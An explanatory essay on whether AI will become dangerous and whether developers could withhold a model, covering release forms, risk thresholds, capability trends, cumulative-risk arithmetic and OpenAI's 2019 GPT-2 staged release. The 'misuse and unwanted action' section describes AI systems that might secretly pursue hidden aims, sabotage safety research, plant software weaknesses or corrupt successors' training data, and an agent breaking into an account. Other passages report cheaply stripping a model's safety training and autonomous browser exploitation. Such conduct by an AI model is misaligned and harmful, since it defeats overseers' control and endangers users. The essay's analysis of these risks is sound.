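# Whether some AI system will eventually be truly dangerous, and whether its developer could choose not to release it

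## What it means to release a model, and what the two claims say

General-purpose AI models write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate computers for users. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The developer, who trains the model, also decides who may use it, whether that is only the developer's own staff, a few chosen partners, paying customers or everybody. That decision matters for public safety because a model that helps a chemist or a software engineer may also help someone make a poison or break into a hospital's computers.

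People who argue about whether to release a model often make two claims together. The danger claim is that if AI keeps improving, some system will eventually be able to cause severe harm, even if every alarm about earlier systems was false. The withholding claim is that the developer of that system could then decide not to release it.

EleutherAI's blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model* accepts both claims, even though it defends the volunteer research group's plan to build and publish a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. InfoQ (2021) named the group's co-founder Connor Leahy as the author. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size could not end the world, and wanted outside researchers to study them "before such models become truly dangerous". It said it would not release a vastly larger model, since no one could know what such a system might be capable of. It also thought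 it futile to try to keep language models away from bad actors. That is consistent with the second claim, because a developer can choose to withhold a model even if doing so achieves little.

### The claims in exact form

The danger claim is existential in the logician's sense, meaning that at least one system, at some time, is able to cause severe harm. It does not specify a present model or a date. If experts raise the alarm about ten models and all ten prove harmless, that record is a reason to doubt their eleventh alarm, but it does not refute the claim, which is false only if no system ever reaches that level of capability. For the same reason, a developer cannot use the claim to determine whether a newly finished model is dangerous. The claim is also conditional on AI progress reaching that level, so someone who expects progress to stop short of it can accept the conditional and still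 expect no dangerous system.

The withholding claim is only that the developer could hold the model back. It does not follow that the developer will, that it would be wise to, or that the public would then be safe. "Could" may mean just that the developer controls the model and nobody forces it to release, or, more strongly, that it can also withstand the consequences of withholding. Knowledge matters too, because a developer that discovers the danger only after release had the power to withhold the model but didn't know it had a reason to. The claim also concerns one developer at a time. If three companies build equally capable models, each could withhold its own, but all three would have to do so to keep the capability out of circulation.

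### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made. The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of data. Pre-training then occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. As the model processes the data, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for each input. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for desirable outputs, alternating this with tests until the model meets its specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access or content filters, to form an AI system.

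These stages overlap. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, may run before, during and after the other stages, and a developer's employees may use a model long before outsiders see it, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview. A developer therefore has to decide separately whether to train the model, whether to use it internally, and whether and in what form to release it. Withholding concerns only the release of a finished or nearly finished model, while pacing, which means deliberately slowing training or release so that safety work can keep up, can begin much earlier.

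### The forms of release

Releasing a model means making it usable by people outside the developer, and there are degrees of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four arrangements matter most to the question of withholding a model. In the first, the developer has not yet released the model at all.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Who can watch the use | Can the developer reverse it? |
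|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff, and AI systems working for them | The developer | Yes |
| Selected partners | People and organisations the developer approves | The developer, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Paid access through the developer's servers | Any customer who accepts the terms | The developer | Yes, except for outputs already delivered |
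| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No one centrally | No |

**Internal use.** Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, possibly with different safeguards and permissions from the public versions. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their definition covers risky uses that the narrower one misses, but it makes it less clear whether outsiders can access a model, which is what matters for withholding.

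Outsiders know little about internal use. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what information developers should disclose about the models involved. A developer can end internal use at any time, but doing so does not undo a theft or an insider's misuse that has already happened. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives both as reasons why testing a model just before release comes too late for some risks.

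A developer can restrict access to a few selected partners, such as security firms, auditors or researchers, as OpenAI did with larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The developer keeps more control if the weights stay on its own servers, because it can read the partners' requests and close their accounts. If partners receive a copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on their honesty and security. The other way to restrict access is to give many people the model but switch off some abilities for most of them.

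**Paid access.** Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a hosting developer can still do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and retire the model. However, the developer sees the requests but often not the purpose behind them. Customers also keep the outputs and can use them to train their own models to imitate the original, a technique known as distillation. Those imitations remain after the developer shuts down the service. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced abilities even from models whose weights are private.

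**Open weights.** Once the developer has put the weights online for download, anyone can run, alter and pass on the model. (Most such models are not fully open source, since their developers keep the training data and code private.) The developer loses all the controls just listed over each downloaded copy. It can ask hosting sites to delete the files, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. Built-in refusals don't last long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

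Running or retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and skill, which can limit who misuses them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this barrier fails when ordinary users download a model after one professional team has removed its safeguards and uploaded the result. The framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself, which gives its frank account of this risk some added credibility.

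A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still release them later, but releasing them is irreversible. The legal scholar Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, inferred that irreversible disclosure combined with unknowable harm favours withholding, but warned that a strict version of this precaution would paralyse useful research. Waiting also delays the benefits of open weights, which let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, small laboratories do safety research, and speakers of neglected languages adapt a model to their needs. For the withholding claim, the irreversibility means that a developer must judge correctly before it releases weights, though it can still withdraw a hosted model after release.

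### Thresholds, safeguards and marginal risk

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model could enable or cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. For example, a developer might write that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide a person without laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. The term is narrower than "risk threshold", which Bengio and colleagues define as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions. They define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, so the same ability can carry very different risks in different settings.

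Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes or a guarded data centre that keeps thieves away from the weights. Because filters are lost when the weights are public, Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models. A hosted model can reasonably be judged with its filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight model has to be judged by the most capability a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. They also make the threshold depend on how much harm a society can absorb. For example, a model that writes computer viruses is less of a threat where hospitals and power companies patch their software promptly.

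Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a common door lock adds almost nothing to what any library offers, while one that finds unknown flaws in banking software within minutes may add a great deal. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that existing research was insufficient to establish it for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

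How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) mentions two, closed models and older technologies, and a release can look harmless compared with the first but alarming compared with the second. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, a new release adds little to what is on sale, though both models may go far beyond a search engine. Bengio and colleagues also object that small marginal increases can add up to a substantial overall risk. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of a major attack by half a percentage point over its predecessor. Each would satisfy a rule that allows increases of less than one point, but together they would raise the chance by five points.

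### Three senses of "dangerous"

"Truly dangerous" might mean any of three things. A model may be *able* to cause severe harm, either by itself or when used by someone with bad intentions and full access. It may be *likely* to cause harm, given who can reach it and what safeguards are in place. Or it may be likely to cause *more harm than would happen anyway*, which is marginal risk.

A model can be dangerous in one of these three senses without being dangerous in the others. One that could design a new pathogen but runs on an isolated, well-guarded computer is dangerous in the sense of ability, and perhaps in no other. An invented pair of models shows how the other two senses differ. If the developer of model A releases it, there is a 6 per cent chance that attackers will use it to cause a disaster, but without it they would turn to a rival product and have a 5.5 per cent chance of succeeding.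 Model B has only a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, but no other tool could do the same. Model A is more likely to cause a disaster, but releasing it adds only half a percentage point of risk. Releasing model B adds a full point, so withholding B would prevent more. Severity also matters, and Crootof rightly lists it separately from likelihood, since a remote chance of a million deaths can outweigh a near-certain nuisance.

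The danger claim requires only that a model be dangerous in the sense of being able to do serious harm. A good case for withholding a model normally also requires that release would make things worse than they would otherwise be. Two people can therefore agree that a model could help to kill thousands and still disagree about releasing it, without either being wrong about the model. EleutherAI's reason for withholding a giant model was that it did not know what the model could do. That reason fits none of the three senses of "dangerous", but a developer may find it sufficient because release is irreversible.

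### Misuse and unwanted action

A model can cause harm through misuse or unwanted action. In misuse, someone deliberately uses the model to do damage, for example to write a program that locks a company's files for ransom. In unwanted action, the model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as deleting records it was supposed to sort or, in the most serious case, secretly working towards its own aims. Bengio and colleagues classify these as malicious use and malfunction. They add a third category, systemic risk, for harms such as mass unemployment that arise from the widespread use of AI.

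Misuse requires access, so keeping outsiders away from a model removes most potential culprits and leaves thieves and insiders. But a model can take unwanted actions whenever it is running, even if it has no customers. Stix and colleagues worry about systems that pursue hidden aims while doing research inside the company, and Charnock and colleagues describe what such a system might do there: manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the training data of its successors. Tse and colleagues even leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does.

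Some cases fall between the two. A company may retrain an open-weight model on harmless documents and unknowingly weaken its refusals, which a criminal then exploits. Or a user may tell an AI agent to get a file, whatever it takes, and the agent decides on its own to break into a colleague's account. Stricter vetting of users would do little to prevent that break-in, because the user is an ordinary employee with an ordinary request.

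## The argument that a dangerous threshold will be crossed

The argument for the danger claim starts from a trend and adds three assumptions about the world:

1. The abilities of AI systems keep growing.
2. Some level of ability is enough to cause severe harm.
3. Nothing stops the growth below that level.
4. Defences and safeguards do not reliably improve before systems reach it.

Therefore some system will eventually be dangerous.

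The premise about a cap is needed because growth that never stops can still stay under a ceiling. For example, a quantity that starts at 0 and rises by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter, and so on, keeps rising for ever but never reaches 2. The premise about defences is needed if "dangerous" means that a model is likely to do severe harm, but not if it means that a model could do severe harm once someone had removed its safeguards.

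### Whether abilities keep growing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues from the steady improvement of AI models. He relies on scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve as developers devote more computing power to them, and points out that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws. He writes that four years earlier models could barely program, whereas they now write most of the big AI companies' code. He thinks one or two more years of such progress would probably yield "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". However, scaling laws are extrapolations from past models and describe general performance, so they don't predict when a model will acquire a specific skill such as designing a virus.

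Anthropic sells these models, so outside measurements carry more weight. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model can complete about half the time. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

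Even forecasters who follow these data closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

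The results from November 2026 show no slowdown on tasks with checkable answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it, against 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. That was above the recent trend, which had itself steepened after late 2024, when developers began training models to reason before they answer. Bogaart and colleagues add that this is just one data point.

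METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace has not changed,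 apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes the unreleased models.

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement could speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report.

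The sceptics' best evidence comes from records of ordinary work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For the same models, at an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmarks implied a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon was roughly 12 minutes. Results also vary a great deal between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

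Work that calls for judgement gives similar results. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also "getting harder to measure". One of the tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks from its own office, including drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its work. The same issue noted that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic setting.

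All this is good reason to distrust forecasts that turn benchmark scores directly into dates, but it doesn't show that growth has stopped. Naam's complaint is only that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. Some abilities may also grow faster than others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so developers can train for it in much the same way as for mathematics and programming. Success at making a pathogen is harder to check, since confirming a result may take weeks in a laboratory. This difference would bring severe cyber harm within reach before severe biological harm, which is also the order in which Amodei expects them.

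### How much ability is enough

Human experts have built nuclear weapons and run biological weapons programmes, so the ability needed to cause severe harm can't be far above human level. But those experts also had money, materials and government support, and a model with the same knowledge still has no laboratory. In many fields, ability is only one of several things an attacker needs.

Software attacks require much less besides ability. Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could exploit the "patch gap", the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' machines (Bogaart et al.). The model studied published fixes for Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It defeated six recent versions for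 about $1,000 each, without human help. The researchers ran the experiment offline and could not repeat it with Chrome. This result falls well short of a catastrophe, but to cause real harm, someone would only have had to put such a page online and attract visitors.

Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, would object that such cases reveal poor security more than powerful AI, as they argue about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?"). They may well be right about the incidents, but this doesn't refute the premise, because a model that needs less skill to break into poorly protected systems can still do serious harm. Their objection does show that there is no fixed level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, since the level depends on how well people protect what the model could attack.

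A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous a model is from its size. EleutherAI faced this difficulty when it defended its plan for an open model like GPT-3. It argued that some safety research, especially interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), requires access to the weights, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which small laboratories could not afford to build. It also estimated that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came with the publication of OpenAI's paper, which revealed how simple it was to build such a model. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI expected a tiny minority of dangerous actors to cause nearly all the damage, and saw no way to stop well-funded ones from getting their own model.

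EleutherAI made one exception, saying it would not release a giant model, such as one with one quadrillion parameters (another word for weights), nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. The group was confident about models of GPT-3's scale because GPT-3 existed and the world had not ended. That reasoning is sound for sizes people have already tried, but it doesn't apply to far larger ones. The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that withholding is futile, since anyone able to build the giant model would presumably have imitators before long. Still, these defenders of open release conceded that an unknown threshold may exist and that a large enough leap could carry a model past it. Today they would have to consider more than size, because models can also improve through better training, as they did after late 2024.

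### What could cap growth

A shortage of computing power is the most obvious thing that could prevent AI from crossing a dangerous threshold. New AI computing capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant. So the supply is still growing fast, and even a marked slowdown would only delay the crossing unless growth leveled off before any model reached the threshold.

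Current training methods might also stop producing progress before a system becomes truly dangerous. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones. The technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. If the worst harms require long-term planning in an unpredictable world, models might not become capable of causing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes AI research as a process "with many potential bottlenecks", although the company also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones, as Mowshowitz complains. METR's finding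 is at most evidence about the next year, and nobody has evidence about the later years that the premise also covers.

People could also decide to stop. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments on a slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). OpenAI wrote the same month that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. But to keep AI from ever crossing the threshold, a slowdown would have to become a cap that bound every capable developer indefinitely. Such a cap would make the premise false, and the argument would have contributed to that, since people would accept the cap largely out of fear of the systems beyond it.

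### Whether defences improve first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticise this argument but accept much of the rest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to go on improving quickly, but they deny that ability determines the outcome. They think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in the models will. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI belongs in the same category as electricity and the internet, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

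They set out their position on a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between an ability and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. To the authors' surprise, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and so these critics see slower progress as the main way to keep society safe. People at the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. People in the "missing quadrant" take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the authors want to ask how to make the trials faster.

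For dangerous systems, this outlook leads to a broad set of defences, including alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. The authors consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond restricting access to them. If they are right, a model could have dangerous abilities and still do little damage because hospitals, banks and governments had prepared.

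The account fits benefits better than attacks. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and doctors, whereas a criminal with a working exploit needs nobody's approval. Attackers face other obstacles, such as a lack of laboratory skill, but a better model may remove them. Useful applications also sometimes spread quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than operators can guard against the risks. This increases what an attacker or a malfunction could disrupt.

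Defenders also have limited time. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. So if a closed model gains a new way of breaking into systems, defenders with access to it have about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. Repairs can help attackers too, as the Firefox experiment illustrates, because each published fix points to a hole that many users have not yet closed. Faster automatic updates would reduce the attackers' advantage.

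So far the damage seems limited. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to Epoch data indicating that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5. This could be because defences kept up or because few criminals tried, and we can't tell which from a count of incidents. Amodei warns in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. The premise requires only that defences are unreliable, so it would be true if they lagged in even one field.

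### What "eventually" adds

The danger claim has no deadline, so it is of little use for planning. It would be true whether a dangerous model appeared next spring or in 300 years. The lack of a deadline also makes the claim harder to reject. Someone who doubts that a model will cross the threshold by 2030 only has to assume slow progress, while someone who doubts that any model ever will has to assume a permanent limit on what models can do. Someone who accepts that a model will have the ability but denies that it will cause harm has to assume that defences will always stay ahead.

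Much of the word's force comes from the way small risks add up. Suppose developers produce *n* generations of models, and call the chance that the first is dangerous p₁, the chance for the second p₂, and so on. The chance that the first is harmless is 1 − p₁. If the generations are independent, multiplying all such terms gives the chance that every one is harmless, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one is dangerous:

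**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)**

If each generation of AI systems has a constant 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that 20 generations are all harmless is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one is dangerous is therefore about 64 per cent, even though each is very likely to be harmless. This chance approaches certainty as the number of generations grows.

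If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, to 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on, the individual risks never add up to more than 10 per cent, however long the series runs. The total risk can't exceed that sum, and its limit is about 9.7 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the first few generations.

| Risk per generation | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | If the series never ends |
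|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 23% | 64% | Approaches 100% |
| 5%, halving each time | 9.4% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 5% divided by the generation's number | 11% | 17% | Approaches 100% |

In the last row, the risk falls to 2.5 per cent for the second generation, 1.7 per cent for the third and 0.25 per cent for the twentieth. A dangerous generation is still certain eventually, because the individual risks add up to an unlimited sum, but it takes more than 500,000 generations for the chance that one has appeared to reach 50 per cent. The conclusion thus depends on the risk per generation not shrinking too fast, and for practical purposes the risk has to stay substantial over the number of generations people care about.

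Disagreement about whether the risk will fall is mostly disagreement about the premises again. Growing ability raises the risk of each new generation, while better safeguards and more resilient institutions lower it. Halving the risk each time is a demanding standard, because by the tenth generation it would have to be about one in 10,000, for a model presumably far more capable than the first. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to think that the risk could fall, but they don't estimate how fast. Faster development also raises the risk over a decade, because it fits in more generations and leaves defenders less time between them.

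If generations are independent, learning that one is harmless does not change the chance that the next is dangerous. Independence is doubtful, since successive models share designs, data and developers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 generations are dangerous and a 95 per cent chance that none is. Each generation then has a 5 per cent risk of being dangerous, and the risk that at least one is dangerous is also 5 per cent. If instead exactly one of the 20 will be dangerous, and each is equally likely to be the one, the risk for each is again 5 per cent but the total risk is 100 per cent. A 5 per cent risk per generation is thus compatible with any total risk from 5 to 100 per cent.

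A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that present methods can produce a dangerous model. If they can, each generation has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if they can't, it has none. The average risk per generation is still 5 per cent, but the total over 20 generations is 44 per cent, not 64. Ten harmless generations would be evidence that present methods can't produce a dangerous model, lowering the chance that they can from 50 to about 26 per cent and the risk from the next generation to 2.6 per cent. The formula is exact, even without independence, if each p is defined as the risk given that every earlier generation proved harmless. But a constant 5 per cent then means that even a long run of harmless models does not lower the risk from the next.

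## Past warnings that proved wrong or early, and what they show

People who doubt that AI will become dangerous often point out that earlier warnings did not come true. One of their standard examples is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI partly withheld for nine months in 2019.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a few opening sentences coherently for a page or more, but it usually needed several tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full version's weights, the training data and the training code.

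The post listed four possible misuses of such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to work out norms for what to publish and what to hold back, which people in biotechnology and computer security had long debated. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the model, but it hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences.

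In May OpenAI decided to release the model in stages, assessing the effects of each version before publishing a larger one. The February version had 124 million parameters (OpenAI originally said 117 million). OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the larger versions in private. Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model, with its code and weights, on 5 November.

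The partners' findings gave some grounds for concern. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November Cornell had also compared different sizes of the model. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's texts, but OpenAI considered that too few to rely on the detector alone.

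OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. For most of the nine-month staged release, the public had only the smaller versions, so OpenAI could not tell from this evidence what people would do with the full one.

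### Critics and defenders in 2019

One objection was that others would soon build the same thing. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that anyone could train such a model in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues then published the weights of a full-sized copy they had made at Brown University (*OpenGPT-2*), before OpenAI released the original.

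Others who could have published a copy held back. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich and later a co-founder of EleutherAI, promised to release one on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. People persuaded Leahy not to release it, and the copy turned out to be significantly worse than the original. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of their own text generator, Grover. OpenAI's example therefore had some influence, but it took only one team to make a full-sized model public.

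Critics also complained that outsiders could not check how dangerous GPT-2 was. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academic researchers, and that it had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. But no manufacturer could fix the public's weakness for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. OpenAI later addressed part of this complaint through its staged release and partnerships.

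Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), argued that withholding the model was the wrong kind of protection. In his view, restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. His examples were Stalin, who could falsify photographs because few people knew this was possible, and Photoshop, which has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang was also unimpressed by the model, since OpenAI's showpiece story gives its unicorns one horn each in one sentence and four in the next.

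Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people depend on written and spoken language far more than on pictures, so they can't simply learn to distrust it. He was mainly worried about astroturfing, the faking of popular support, because a model could instantly write any number of different comments in favour of any cause. He expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months, but thought researchers should practise deciding whether to release a model on a case where little was at stake. MIT Technology Review quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, making a similar defence. He said AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and had to create them if none existed.

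Howard could not decide whether the model should be released. Releasing it would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding of what it could do. A delay of a couple of months at least gave them some warning. But even a short delay can be hard to maintain. Solaiman recounts that when Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through its servers.

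### Clark's verdict five years later

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) compared the warnings with what had happened since. All the misuses that OpenAI listed occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and so far they had mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was probably the mass production of low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

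Clark, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of itself would do with the model, because few organisations had that much skill. Misuse became common only when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT opened the technology to everybody else. OpenAI had also run too few experiments. It had tested whether people believed synthetic news, for example, but had no evidence for its warning about impersonation.

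Clark also did not think that a successful restriction would have lasted. By his deliberately generous estimates, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. He suspected that withholding the model had led people to make more copies, to prove OpenAI wrong. He named Grover as an example, but Grover's developers also adopted a staged release, so it is equally an example of OpenAI's caution spreading.

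The alarm was wrong about GPT-2 and early about text generators in general. Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often foresee what will happen, but have a poor record on when, on what scale and how badly. That is compatible with the claim that some AI system will eventually be truly dangerous, which gives no date. It is a much bigger problem for a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, because that decision depends on timing and severity.

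### When "crying wolf" is a fair objection

In the fable, a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop listening, and then a real wolf comes. People who make the "crying wolf" objection about AI infer that the latest alarm is false because experts also raised alarms about earlier systems, which proved harmless.

Past false alarms are weak evidence against a new warning if they all concerned weaker systems. GPT-2's failure to ruin public debate is hardly evidence about a model that can break into a bank. But the false alarms matter more if the same people kept getting it wrong with the same methods, because whatever misled them before is probably still misleading them. Some of the people are the same. Clark and Dario Amodei both signed the GPT-2 post and were at Anthropic when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But their methods had changed. In 2019 OpenAI mostly imagined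 what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic pointed to security flaws that its model had already found.

It can also be hard to tell which alarms were false. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Because little went wrong on the day, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. Similarly, someone who gives each of twenty models a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous should expect about nineteen to be harmless, so that outcome would not show that the estimates were wrong.

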